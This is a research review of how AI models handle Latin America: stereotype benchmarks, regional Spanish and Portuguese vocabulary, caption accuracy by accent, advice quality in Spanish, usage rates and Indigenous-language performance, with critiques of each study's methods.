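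Raters disagreed most about negative traits. About a quarter of the pairs had at least two ratings. In the fifth of these with the most disagreement, negative traits were almost three times as common as in the rest.

| Kind of attribute | Rating for own country | Rating for other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4.27 | 3.53 |
| Neutral | 4.20 | 3.57 |
| Negative | 3.51 | 3.43 |

Participants rated negative stereotypes about their own country as slightly better known than those about other countries, even though Ivetta and colleagues think that people are reluctant to admit that such stereotypes are well known. They rated positive and neutral stereotypes about their own country strikingly highly, perhaps because people hear their own country praised more often than foreigners do. Whichever explanation is right, a dataset that kept only the associations on which everyone agreed would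 lose many of the negative ones, which are the most important for detecting harm.

The 83 participants were not typical Latin Americans, since they were attending an AI conference or a hackathon and about 92% said they could read and write English. Their answers probably omit stereotypes that circulate among farm workers in Honduras, for example. Many of the associations they wrote down are about other groups, such as Germans or Japanese people.

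### When a true answer counts as bias

To test models with LACES, the team turned each association into a BBQ-style question in English. A speaker mentions a Chilean friend and, say, a Bolivian friend, and the model must say who is "commonly associated with" the attribute. The right answer is always "unknown".

They also tried two ways of reducing bias without retraining the model. In the first, explanation, the model must say which answers rest on invalid assumptions before choosing one. In the second, reprompting, the model answers and is then told to remove bias from its answer and try again. Scores use BBQ's formula, in which 0 means no bias and 1 means the model always picks the nationality in the dataset.

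| Model | LACES, no treatment | LACES, explanation | LACES, reprompting | BBQ, no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Across six models, explanation lowered the LACES score by an average of 43% and the BBQ score by 95%. Reprompting lowered them by 54% and 87%, respectively. Ivetta and colleagues conclude that the usual methods are brittle when applied to regional knowledge.

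The percentages exaggerate the difference. GPT-5.2's score on BBQ fell from 0.02 to 0, a 100% cut, while its LACES score fell from 0.41 to 0.13, a 68% cut. SeeGULL, another collection of traits linked to nationalities, is a fairer comparison. Language models proposed its stereotypes and people checked them. Explanation lowered the SeeGULL scores by 61%.

The bigger problem is that LACES counts some cultural knowledge as bias. Only 338 of its associations, or 7%, are negative traits. The largest group, with 792, is food and drink. It pairs Chile with *piscola*, a drink of pisco and cola that Chileans consider their own. If someone asks which friend is commonly associated with *piscola*, "the Chilean friend" is a sensible answer, but LACES scores it as prejudice. Karmim and colleagues give models a point for knowing this kind of fact, so a model that learned more about Latin America could do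 better on their test and worse on LACES.

This could explain both the high scores and the weak effect of the treatments. A model told to reconsider may rightly keep its answer about *piscola* and withdraw the one about dishonest Colombians. Separate scores for the 338 negative traits would show whether this happens, but the published results combine all topics. The questions are also in English, so the results can't show whether English safeguards work in Spanish.

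### Stories about people from the region

Multiple-choice tests make a model choose between two groups, which it rarely has to do in ordinary use. People more often ask for a story, a lesson or an advertisement, and the model fills in the details itself. Recent models score almost perfectly on BBQ (99.7% for Claude Opus 4.6), so Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) studied stories instead in *StereoTales*.

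Researchers asked 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for stories of about 200 words. Each request gave the main character one trait, such as having a low income or being from South or Central America, and a situation, such as a job interview. With 79 traits and 36 situations, each model wrote 2,844 stories in each of ten languages, for a total of about 650,000 across all models. Three other models then read each story and recorded the character's age, education, job and other traits.

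To find associations, the team calculated

lift = P(trait b | trait a) ÷ P(trait b)

If 20% of all characters had only basic education, but 48% of those from South or Central America did, the lift would be 2.4. The team kept associations that had a lift of at least 2 and were unlikely to be due to chance. They then asked 247 people in Britain which ones reinforced a harmful stereotype, and about eight people rated each association.

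Fourteen of the 23 models disproportionately often gave characters from South or Central America only a basic education, with a lift of 2.4. Four models did the same for characters from Oceania. Le Jeune and colleagues also list associations for each language.

| Trait in the request | Trait that the models added | Languages (of 10) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| From South or Central America | Basic education | 10 | 2.5 |
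| Low income | From South or Central America | 10 | 2.3 |
| Illiterate | From South or Central America | 8 | 1.5 |
| Manual trade | From South or Central America | 7 | 2.4 |
| Precarious work | From South or Central America | 6 | 1.7 |

The number of languages is weaker evidence than the number of models, because the same list links North America to basic education in nine languages. But that link doesn't appear when the stories in all languages are combined, while the one for South and Central America does.

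Real differences in schooling between regions do not seem to fully explain why models give Latin American characters a basic education. People in sub-Saharan Africa have on average fewer years of schooling than people in Latin America, so models that only reflected those differences would give characters from sub-Saharan Africa a basic education at least as often. In the combined results, none of the 23 models linked sub-Saharan Africa with basic education strongly enough to be listed. Even an accurate statistic would be a poor guide for writing about a Peruvian at a job interview, since millions of Peruvians have degrees.

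Newer models were no better than older ones, and there was no detectable difference between model sizes. Models that users rank higher had slightly more harmful associations. The amount of training text in a language had no clear relation to the number of harmful associations in that language. More Spanish text could therefore improve a model's knowledge of facts about the region without changing its stereotypes.

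The language of the request changes which stereotypes appear. About half of a model's harmful associations occurred in only one or two languages. Spanish and Portuguese shared more of these associations with each other than with most other languages, probably because models set stories in both languages mainly in Latin America. In English, the typical stereotype was of a Latin American immigrant with little education. A company that tested its product only in English would miss some of the stereotypes its Brazilian and Mexican customers see.

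Telling the model to avoid stereotypical depictions reduced the harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters had little effect. Asking models to check their own stories is less promising. When models rated the same associations as the British panel, they judged stereotypes about income, education and employment, the main ones about Latin Americans in the stories, to be less harmful than the panel did.

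The British panel may have missed some of the harm. It gave the link between Latin Americans and basic education an average rating of 3.3 out of 5, and the same link for Oceania 4.6. The gap could be due to chance because so few people rated each association, but a panel in Lima or São Paulo might well have rated the link for Latin Americans higher.

StereoTales treats Latin Americans as one group, so it can't show whether a model describes Bolivians differently from Chileans. SESGO and LACES cover such differences between neighbours, but only with multiple-choice questions. Asking a model for the same story about a Venezuelan and a Peruvian in Lima would combine the two approaches and come closer to measuring the stereotypes that Latin Americans hold about one another.

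## How products handle regional speech and serve everyday needs

Most requests to a chatbot are for everyday tasks, such as writing to a landlord, dictating a message or finding out where to vote, and have little to do with a country's culture or what people think of its neighbours. For these tasks, the product has to understand local words, write in a form that suits the reader, and answer as reliably in Spanish or Portuguese as in English.

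### Which country's Spanish models recognise

*It's the same but not the same* (Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 30 multiple-choice questions, 20 on grammar and 10 on vocabulary. The prompt assigned the model a home region and asked for the option that sounded most natural there. One question was whether "you're late, get dressed and run" should end in *corre* or *córrele*. *Córrele* is right for Mexico and Central America, and *corre* everywhere else. Each model answered the same questions for seven varieties, six of which are in the table.

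| Variety | Right answers, GPT-4o (of 30) | Average of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 29 | 22.7 |
| Chile | 24 | 16.6 |
| Caribbean mainland | 22 | 15.4 |
| Mexico and Central America | 21 | 14.8 |
| Andes | 21 | 13.7 |
| Caribbean islands | 21 | 13.6 |

Every model did best on the Spanish of Spain. The differences between the Latin American varieties are less reliable, because a score of 21 out of 30 has a margin of error of about five questions either way.

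Some of the expected answers are also debatable. For Mexico and Central America, the vocabulary question that models missed most often was about the word for a bus. The answer key accepts *colectivo* or *bus*, but many people in Mexico City say *camión*. For Spain, eight of the nine models lost a point by choosing *esta agua* ("this water"), which grammar books prescribe, over *este agua*, which many Spaniards say. A model can therefore fail for following the written standard instead of common speech, even when it has good knowledge of the country.

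*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) tested only vocabulary, but with far more words. The words came from VARILEX, a database of 934 concepts in which local linguists marked the words that people in each country mainly use. For "car", it lists *auto*, *automóvil*, *carro*, *coche*, *concho* and *máquina*. Spain mainly uses *coche*, while Argentina uses *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*.

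Kawasaki told ten models they were from a certain country and asked them two types of question. The first type was a yes-or-no question about whether they usually used a particular word. These results are hard to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes to only about 90 of 10,164 questions, perhaps because it tends not to claim a person's habits. The score for this part, F1, also favors yes answers. A program that always answered yes would have scored 0.667, higher than eight of the ten models.

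The second type of question gave the model a list of words and asked it to pick all those it would use. Kawasaki compared the model's choices with the words that VARILEX marks for that country:

J = (words in both sets) ÷ (words in either set)

adjusted score = (J − E) ÷ (1 − E)

E is the value of J that random picks would produce on average. The adjusted score is 1 for a perfect answer and about 0 for a random one. A model that answers *coche* for every country scores 1 on Spain. On Argentina, J is 1 ÷ 3 and E is 0.14, so its adjusted score is 0.22. It scores 0 on a country where nobody says *coche*.

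GPT-4o did best with an average of 0.346, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with 0.334. Picking the first few options would have scored 0.137. Nine of the ten models scored highest on Spain. Kawasaki tested no people, so it's unclear how close a Colombian would come to a perfect score on Colombia.

The result for Equatorial Guinea, a former Spanish colony in Africa, suggests that models partly fall back on Spain's vocabulary. The country has the least web text of the 21 countries, yet it ranked third in the word lists, behind Spain and Argentina. Its vocabulary is among the closest to Spain's, so a model that used Spain's words would often be right. Across all 21 countries, word-list scores were generally more closely related to how much a country's vocabulary differs from Spain's than to how much web text it has. The statistical evidence for this is weak because there are so few countries,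 but it fits the pattern in both studies.

Chile's low scores probably reflect problems with the test more than weaknesses in the models. All ten models did worst on Chile in the word lists, and the weakest and strongest scored almost the same, between 0.125 and 0.152. Kawasaki suggests that Chile's distinctive vocabulary is the reason, but by the same measure, the vocabularies of two other countries differ more from Spain's, and the models still scored higher on them. In the test by Mayor-Rocher and colleagues, GPT-4o got nine of the ten vocabulary questions right for Chile, though the questions may have been easier because they included famous Chilean words such as *weón* (a familiar word for a friend). Still, when good and bad models all score near chance on one country, that country's answer key needs checking, and Kawasaki acknowledges that flaws in the labels may have affected the results.

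### The variety models write in

Both studies tested recognition, but a model that recognises Spain's words best may not write like a Spaniard. De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues examined a translation model that rarely used *vosotros*, even though it was trained on a large amount of text from Spain.

One possible explanation is that all of Latin America uses *ustedes*, so that form outnumbers *vosotros* in the training text. The words for a bus or a drinking straw, however, vary by country, and Spain's word appears in more text than most of the others. If this is right, a model would tend to combine Latin American grammar with the vocabulary of whichever country publishes most. That would suit Argentines poorly in both vocabulary and grammar, since *vos* is a minority form even within Latin America. Testing this explanation would require asking current chatbots to write the same letter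 for readers in several countries and counting the regional forms.

The consequences for an individual are usually small, because anyone can ask the chatbot to change a foreign word. The consequences are greater for a company or school that sends thousands of generated texts without checking each one.

### Portuguese, where Brazil dominates

Brazil has most of the Portuguese speakers and most of the Portuguese text, and complaints about how products handle regional speech come from people in Portugal. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that Portuguese universities built because European Portuguese was underrepresented in both training data and tests. One of the report's tests has 70 sentences with a gap. For "I'm going to the ___ station to buy a ticket", the choices are *comboios*, Portugal's word for trains, and *trem*, Brazil's. The model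 should choose Portugal's word by default.

That rule suits a model for Portugal but would be a strange requirement for a general one. Since about four in five speakers are Brazilian, *trem* is the better guess when nothing indicates the country. It is fairer to criticise models for writing Brazilian Portuguese even when the context points to Portugal. *P3B3* (2026) tests which variety models write, using 74 multi-turn conversations that experts worded to favour neither variety. The conversations lead the model to subjects for which the two countries use different words, such as table football. The models tended to write Brazilian Portuguese, and attempts to steer them to Portugal's variety had mixed success.

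The problem also affects models that describe pictures. *AMALIA-VL* (2026) reports that general models shown images of Portuguese culture invent details or default to Brazilian Portuguese.

Portugal has more web pages per inhabitant than Brazil, but Brazil's far larger total has more effect on a model. So even if a small country such as Uruguay had its fair share of Spanish text, that wouldn't be enough to make models write Uruguayan Spanish.

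Extra training can help, however. AMALIA's training included just 5.8 billion tokens from Portugal's web archive. The model matched other open models of similar size on most translated tests and beat them on the tests made for Portugal. A country without a web archive would have to collect the text first.

The Portuguese tests treat Brazilian Portuguese as one variety, so they don't measure whether a model handles the Portuguese of Recife or Porto Alegre as well as that of São Paulo. Brazil's dominance therefore doesn't mean that all Brazilians are well represented.

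### How well software transcribes different accents

Speech recognition converts recorded speech into text for captions, dictation and telephone services. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of words the software replaced (substitutions), D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions), and N the number of words spoken. Suppose an Argentine says *vos tenés que bajar en la esquina* ("you have to get off at the corner") and the software writes *voz tienes que bajar la esquina ya*. It replaced two words, left out *en* and added *ya*, so the error rate is 4 ÷ 7, or 57%. The measure counts all mistakes equally, even though writing *voz* ("voice") for *vos* merely looks odd while leaving out a *no* would reverse the meaning.

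YouTube has only one automatic captioning option for Spanish. In *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, Jimenez and Kern (2026) tested whether it works equally well for different accents. They uploaded about six and a half hours of recordings and compared the captions with human transcripts. They also measured how many names of people, places and other entities the captions got right.

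| Country | Speakers | Word error rate (%) | Named entities right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 43 | 24 | 81 |
| Chile | 31 | 22 | 84 |
| Colombia | 33 | 22 | 84 |
| Venezuela | 23 | 22 | 82 |
| Peru | 38 | 20 | 85 |
| Mexico | 105 | 18 | 91 |
| Puerto Rico (women only) | 5 | 16 | 89 |

The captions had about one error for every four words spoken by Argentines and one for every five or six spoken by Mexicans. A deaf viewer would notice the difference, but accent may not be the cause.

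The Mexican recordings came from talks given on stage, while the others came from volunteers who mostly read short sentences aloud. Unlike the others, the Mexican transcripts were entirely in lower case, and the main results counted differences in capitalization as errors. The paper gives Mexican error rates of 19% for women and 20% for men, so the overall rate of 18% can't be right. Puerto Rico's good result comes from recordings of five women.

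Jimenez and Kern then used a statistical model to separate the effects of country, sex, pitch and loudness. Once they accounted for loudness, no difference between countries was statistically significant, which weakens the claim in their abstract that the disparities can be attributed to particular dialects. Loudness may vary with the microphone and the room, in which case the captions would be worse for some countries only because of how the volunteers recorded themselves. It may also vary with regional habits of speech. Recording people from every country with the same equipment would help to distinguish these explanations.

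The study didn't include Spain, so it can't show whether Latin Americans get worse captions than Spaniards. It suggests the gaps are smaller than those Rachael Tatman found in YouTube's English captions in 2017, when the error rate was 30% for men from California and 55% for men from Scotland. YouTube has probably improved its software since then, which would narrow the gaps in English too.

A separate captioning option for Argentina might reduce errors there. Jimenez and Kern cite research in which systems trained on many dialects at once did worse on each dialect than systems trained for that dialect alone. They also cite a 2018 test in which the accuracy of Google's voice assistant varied across five kinds of Spanish, including U.S. Spanish. But a system for one country needs enough recordings from that country, and the open collections are small. The one that supplied the recordings for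 six of the seven countries has 37 hours of speech from 176 people. Its script was originally written for Mexican Spanish, and its makers recorded the Puerto Ricans and Venezuelans in New York, San Francisco and London. The collection of Mexican talks has 24 hours from 102 men and 40 women.

These recordings were used only to test the captions, and YouTube doesn't publish which accents are in its training recordings. Jimenez and Kern suggest that the captions worked well for Puerto Ricans because the island's link to the United States made them better represented in the training recordings, but this is a guess.

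Open recordings of Brazilian Portuguese also cover the country unevenly. CORAA, a corpus of about 290 hours that Brazilian researchers released in 2021, draws mainly on collections from São Paulo, Minas Gerais and Recife and has little from the Amazon or the far south. *CAMÕES* (2025), a speech benchmark for European Portuguese, cites two newer Brazilian datasets. One contains spontaneous speech in the accent of São Paulo. The other is MuPe Life Stories, which its creators used to check whether speech recognition was biased against some groups of speakers. A test recorded only in São Paulo can't detect a gap in accuracy between speakers from São Paulo and Recife, and a single error rate for Brazilian Portuguese would hide it.

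### Health, elections and moderation

A model that scores nearly equally in two languages on school subjects may not give equally good advice in both, because advice depends on where the user lives. The best check is to ask the model the same practical question in both languages and compare the answers.

In *Better to Ask in English* (2023), Yiqiao Jin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 medical questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. The English answers were more often correct and more consistent. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the gap between English and Spanish has since nearly closed on translated knowledge tests. It has probably narrowed for general medical facts too, such as the symptoms of dengue.

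Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, the newsrooms Proof News and Factchequeado asked five AI models the same voting questions in Spanish and English. More than half of the Spanish answers contained wrong information, compared with 43% of the English ones. In one Spanish answer, Anthropic's Claude told the user to contact the electoral authorities of their country and gave Mexico and Venezuela as examples.

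Unlike a gap in medical knowledge, that mistake came from treating Spanish as a clue that the user lived outside the United States, even though tens of millions of people there speak it. If the question had been in English, the usual guess that a voter is American would have been right. The test concerned American voters and used models that are now two years old. The newsrooms also queried the models directly rather than through the consumer chatbots built on them. A chatbot that can search the web and access the user's location should make this mistake less often.

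The clearest comparison of content moderation in Spanish and English dates from April 2020. The campaign group Avaaz examined about a hundred Facebook posts with coronavirus claims that fact-checkers had found to be false. Facebook had put no warning on 70% of the Spanish posts, compared with 29% of the English ones. The sample was small, and Meta, which owns Facebook, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025, so the gap may be quite different now. The comparison still shows that a platform can apply the same rule much less thoroughly in Spanish than in English.

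These studies measured unequal service in the form of wrong answers and missing warnings. They didn't follow the people who read the answers, so it's unknown how many missed a registration deadline or took a useless remedy. The bias test by Robles and colleagues didn't follow users either.

Other harms are plausible inferences from the results on vocabulary and knowledge. In Chile and much of the Andes, a *guagua* is a baby, while in Cuba and Puerto Rico it is a bus. A model that handles Chilean vocabulary poorly could misread a mother's question about her *guagua*, although a mention of fever would normally make the meaning clear. A Peruvian who asks how to register a birth could get the procedure for Spain, because models have tended to be more accurate about Spain. Moderation software could make similar mistakes with *coger*, an everyday word for "take" in Spain and a vulgar word for sex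 in Mexico and Argentina. A filter trained on posts from Mexico might remove a Spaniard's harmless comment, and one trained on posts from Spain might miss harassment in Mexico. Measuring how often these errors occur in current products would require separate tests for each country.

### Wide use and unequal quality

Microsoft estimates that a larger share of working-age people used generative AI in Latin America than worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to TeleSemana's *Se ensancha la brecha de uso de la IA* (2026).

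| Country or group | Share of working-age people (%) |
|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 29.7 |
| Global North | 28.8 |
| Colombia | 25.9 |
| Dominican Republic | 25.8 |
| Uruguay | 25.7 |
| Panama | 24.2 |
| Chile | 24.0 |
| Argentina | 23.4 |
| Mexico | 21.4 |
| Brazil | 20.2 |
| World | 18.8 |
| Global South | 16.2 |

Murillo (2026) reports in *País aumenta uso de IA generativa y mantiene liderazgo en la región* that Costa Rica's rate of generative AI use rose from 28.5% and is the highest in Latin America and the Caribbean. The list of countries leaves out some of the region's poorer ones, such as Honduras and Bolivia, where use may be lower.

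Microsoft's earlier report, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), explains how the company estimates the number of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during the period. Microsoft starts with anonymous data on how people use its own products, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. The estimate is probably less certain in countries where most people go online only by phone, because Microsoft's data come largely from computers.

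These figures suggest that the imbalance in data has not excluded Latin Americans from AI. A quarter of working-age Colombians use chatbots, which would be unlikely if chatbots were useless in Spanish. The shares for all nine countries are well above the Global South average, and Costa Rica's is above the Global North average.

Usage figures don't show that these users get the same quality as users elsewhere. They count someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up the same as someone who uses one all day. People also use flawed products when they are free and nothing better exists. Costa Rica has the region's highest rate of use, yet GPT-4o's yes-or-no score (F1) on Costa Rican vocabulary was the third lowest of the 21 countries in Kawasaki's study. F1 is a flawed measure, but the contrast at least shows that a country can use AI heavily even when models don't handle its vocabulary well.

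Low use does not prove poor quality either. Microsoft reports that GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English on a demanding knowledge test, but Japan ranked only 48th in the world for use. Use in Japan has been growing quickly, which Microsoft attributes partly to improvements in Japanese. Use also rose in South Korea after the release of GPT-5, which handled Korean better. The timing is consistent with better language quality increasing use, but new features and national policies could also explain some of the growth.

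If language quality had a similar effect in Latin America, better handling of national varieties might raise use there too, but poor handling is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In the first quarter of 2026, 44.2% of working-age people in Spain used AI, about twice the share in Mexico a quarter later. Models are somewhat more accurate about Spain than about Mexico, but people in both countries use the same products in largely the same language. Income, internet access and the kinds of jobs people have are more likely to explain most of the gap. Microsoft attributes the Global South's lag to electricity, connections and digital skills. In the South, 65.7% of people have internet access and 48.2% have basic digital skills, compared with 90.1% and 70.1% in the North.

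Gaps in quality matter more when people use AI to learn, because a student is less able than an expert to notice a wrong answer. According to Copilot data reported by TeleSemana, education and learning make up a larger share of the Microsoft chatbot's use in the Global South than in the North.

National averages also combine people the products serve very differently. Mexico's 21.4% covers both Spanish speakers in the capital and people in the mountains of Puebla whose first language is Nahuatl.

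## Indigenous languages of Latin America

Language models often lack basic competence in Indigenous languages, as well as knowledge of local words and facts. A Honduran can still use a chatbot whose Spanish seems slightly foreign, but someone in the mountains of Puebla who writes to it in Nahuatl may get an answer in Spanish or one that misses the question.

### Little text, much of it religious

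Lucas, Burgueño and colleagues (2025), staff of the consultancy LLYC, counted how much text each of seven Indigenous languages has online, then tested models in those languages. The Inter-American Development Bank published their study, *El desempeño de la inteligencia artificial en el uso de lenguas indígenas*, and Microsoft sponsored it. The table includes Basque for comparison.

| Language | Speakers (thousands) | Wikipedia articles (thousands) | Share of Common Crawl (%) | Posts on X per year (thousands) |
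|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 7,000 | 24 | 0.0006 | 7,231 |
| Guaraní | 6,500 | 5 | 0.0008 | 985 |
| Aymara | 1,906 | 5 | 0.0001 | 2,387 |
| Nahuatl | 1,793 | 4 | none | 1,650 |
| K'iche' | 1,055 | none | none | 375 |
| Mapuche | 150 | none | none | 20 |
| Basque | 750 | 448 | 0.04 | 2,912 |

A crawl of 2.7 billion pages included about 16,000 in Quechua. Quechua's representation ratio is about 0.007, compared with 0.62 for Spanish. Basque has about a tenth as many speakers as Quechua but more than 60 times as many pages, so a small population can't explain the shortage.

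By one count, Quechua speakers post more on X than Basque speakers do, but web crawlers collect little from social networks. The count is rough because it depends on language-identification programs, which often fail. Ten popular programs recognised Spanish, but only five recognised Quechua, three K'iche' and two Mapuche. A developer who filters a crawl with a program that doesn't recognise Mapuche will lose every Mapuche page.

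Much of the text available to researchers is religious or official. Wayuunaiki, for example, has about 420,000 speakers in Colombia and Venezuela. Its training text in *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2025 Shared Tasks on Machine Translation* (de Gibert, Pugh and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Bible, grammar books, short stories, a dictionary and the Colombian constitution. Researchers like Bibles because the numbered verses make it easy to match each passage with its Spanish translation. But a model trained on these sources gets few examples of everyday language, such as a conversation about a phone bill.

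Other pages are the output of translation software. In 2024 Brian Thompson and colleagues found that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in languages with little data, though their study was not specific to Latin America. A model trained on such pages learns the software's mistakes as if they were correct usage.

Genuine text can also be hard to combine. Quechua writers disagree over whether to write with three vowels or five, so "lake" appears as both *qucha* and *qocha*. Nahuatl has about 30 variants. The AmericasNLP training data mix several of them with colonial-era Nahuatl, while the test sentences are in Huasteca Nahuatl.

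### One Quechua word in pieces

Quechua builds long words by adding endings to a root. One of the test prompts that Lucas and colleagues used contained *inversionistakunapaq*, "for investors". It consists of the Spanish loanword *inversionista*, the plural ending *-kuna* and the ending *-paq*, "for". A vocabulary built mostly from English and Spanish might split it like this (the split is invented):

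invers | ion | ista | k | una | pa | q

The first three pieces are common in Spanish, so a model probably recognises the part that means "investor". The splitting program broke up both Quechua endings. It cut *-kuna* in two because it used *una*, the very frequent Spanish word for "a", as a piece. If a Bolivian writer spells the last ending *-paj*, the pieces change again.

A Quechua noun can take one of seven possessive endings or none, can be singular or plural, and can take one of about ten case forms, counting the one without an ending. That makes 8 × 2 × 10 = 160 forms, while a Spanish noun usually has two. Most of the 160 will never occur in a small corpus, but a model that had the root and the 17 endings as separate tokens could still build and interpret all of them. Tokens that don't match the endings cost more and make this pattern harder to learn from few examples.

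### The development bank's test

Lucas and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3. They asked each model to write an article, write a message, and summarise or discuss a document. Each model did each task twice, once from a short prompt and once from a detailed one, which gave 30 answers per language.

Interpreters of Nahuatl, Aymara, Mapuche, Quechua and Guaraní helped evaluate the answers. The scores run from 0 to 10 and cover eleven aspects in three groups. Expression includes grammar and fluency, comprehension includes whether the model understood and finished the task, and culture includes cultural bias, offensive language and appropriate formality. Spanish was the reference and received 10 on every aspect.

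| Language | Expression | Comprehension | Culture | Average | Three proprietary models | Two open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 4.53 | 4.48 | 2.15 | 3.72 | 4.35 | 2.78 |
| Nahuatl | 3.70 | 3.77 | 2.80 | 3.42 | 4.89 | 1.22 |
| Guaraní | 2.68 | 2.88 | 2.73 | 2.77 | 3.35 | 1.89 |
| Aymara | 3.08 | 2.48 | 2.02 | 2.53 | 3.05 | 1.75 |
| K'iche' | 0.42 | 0.43 | 2.90 | 1.25 | 1.85 | 0.35 |
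| Basque | 7.58 | 6.03 | 7.15 | 6.92 | 8.66 | 4.32 |
| Catalan | 8.62 | 8.02 | 9.12 | 8.58 | 9.56 | 7.11 |

Only 54% of the answers to questions in Indigenous languages looked correct at first sight. Another 35% were in the wrong language, split about evenly between Spanish and English, and 11% mixed languages or kept repeating the same words. Questions in Guaraní got Spanish answers 37% of the time, and questions in Mapuche got English answers 30% of the time. The answers averaged 28% of the length of the Spanish ones, and only 14% for Mapuche.

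The large difference between Basque and every Indigenous language is convincing, but the more detailed results are not. Each percentage for a single language is based on 30 answers, so the true figure for Guaraní, reported as 37%, could be anywhere from about 20% to 54%. The scores appear to be based on 15 marks per aspect. The score table includes K'iche' but not Mapuche, although the acknowledgements name a Mapuche interpreter and none for K'iche'.

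The team also wrote the prompts with translation software or, where none existed, with a language model. No translation software covered K'iche', so its very low scores may partly reflect prompts that even a native speaker wouldn't have understood. Its culture score, the highest of the five Indigenous languages, is misleading because answers that convey almost nothing are unlikely to offend anyone.

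The study's reported averages of 2.4 for expression, 2.3 for comprehension and 2.1 for culture appear to be miscalculated, because they equal the sum of the five published scores divided by six. Dividing by five gives 2.9, 2.8 and 2.5, which are still very low.

Lucas and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the amount of Wikipedia text in a language and that language's score. Much of this correlation comes from Spanish, Catalan and Basque. Nahuatl has fewer Wikipedia articles than Guaraní or Aymara but scored higher than both.

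The team also asked a separate set of questions and checked the answers by translating them back into Spanish. Models tended to explain natural phenomena through myths when asked in an Indigenous language, and did so twice as often in Quechua as in Guaraní. When asked in Quechua how the world was made, they referred to the earth goddess Pachamama or the sun god. The few times a model named the current period, it chose the time of the Incas, Mayas or Aztecs. Training text full of folklore could explain these answers. A teacher in Cusco who asks in Quechua what causes lightning will usually want a scientific explanation.

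All five models date from 2024. Newer ones are probably better, as suggested by Claude's rising scores in Yoruba, a West African language. However, Yoruba has far more speakers than Quechua, and Global-MMLU includes no languages Indigenous to the Americas.

### Translation contests

The longest series of measurements comes from AmericasNLP, a workshop on language technology for the Indigenous languages of the Americas. It runs contests in which teams receive the same training data and translate the same test sentences, mostly from Spanish into languages such as Aymara, Bribri (Costa Rica) and Shipibo-Konibo (Peru).

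The organisers score translations with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters in the program's output with those in a human translation:

chrF = 100 × 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

P is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the human translation, and R is the share of the human translation's sequences that also occur in the output. The full measure averages over sequences of one to six characters. A newer version, chrF++, also counts single words and pairs of words.

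Suppose the right word is *wasiykunapi*, "in my houses", and a program writes *wasikunapi*, "in houses". BLEU, an older measure, counts matching words and would give no credit for it. If chrF counts only three-letter sequences, the output has eight and the human translation has nine, with six in common. P is therefore 6/8, or 0.75, R is 6/9, or 0.67, and the score is 68. This partial credit makes chrF fairer to languages with long words, but it can also give serious mistakes high scores. If the right word is *wasiyman*, "to my house", a program that writes *wasiymanta*, "from my house", scores 94.

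| Language | 2021 baseline | 2021 best | 2023 best | 2025 best (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaraní | 19.3 | 33.6 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| Quechua | 30.4 | 34.3 | 39.5 | 32.7 |
| Aymara | 15.7 | 28.3 | 36.2 | 31.2 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 12.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 25.8 |
| Nahuatl | 15.7 | 26.6 | 27.3 | 22.4 |
| Bribri | 6.8 | 16.5 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Otomí | 5.4 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 12.8 |

The 2025 figures are lower, but they use chrF++, which usually gives lower scores than chrF, so they don't show that translations got worse. *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2021 Shared Task on Open Machine Translation* (Mager and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best systems in the first contest beat the baseline by an average of 12.97 points. The abstract of *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2023 Shared Task on Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues, 2023) puts the next gain at 9.64 points, but the paper's table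 gives an average of 3.6 for the ten languages that were in both contests.

Most of that gain came from Bribri, Aymara, Guaraní and Quechua. The University of Sheffield team, which won in 2023, started from NLLB-200, a Meta translation model that already covered Aymara, Guaraní and Quechua. Nahuatl, Otomí and Shipibo-Konibo, which the model didn't cover, gained less than a point each.

In 2025 the organisers used a version of Sheffield's method as the baseline. Only one of the three teams in the translation contest beat it for any language, by 0.8 points for translation into Quechua and 1.0 point for translation from Rarámuri into Spanish. De Gibert and colleagues conclude that translation into Indigenous languages has plateaued because data is scarce. But few teams entered, and the ranking excluded models without public weights, so this conclusion may not apply to the best models.

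One team also gave GPT-4o mini a grammar book, dictionary entries, two sample translations and a draft to correct. The model scored nearly as high as the team's specialised system when translating into Spanish (26.4 against 26.6), but lower when translating into the Indigenous languages (18.8 against 22.0). GPT-4o mini was good enough at Spanish to polish a rough draft, but it was much weaker in the Indigenous languages.

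The 2026 contest asked teams to caption pictures of Indigenous cultures instead of translating. AmericasNLP says it chose this task because communities that want to revive their languages need teaching materials, which are expensive to make. Eight teams entered. *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning* (Bui, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) calls the task "largely unsolved". The best captions were understandable but lacked detail and cultural knowledge.

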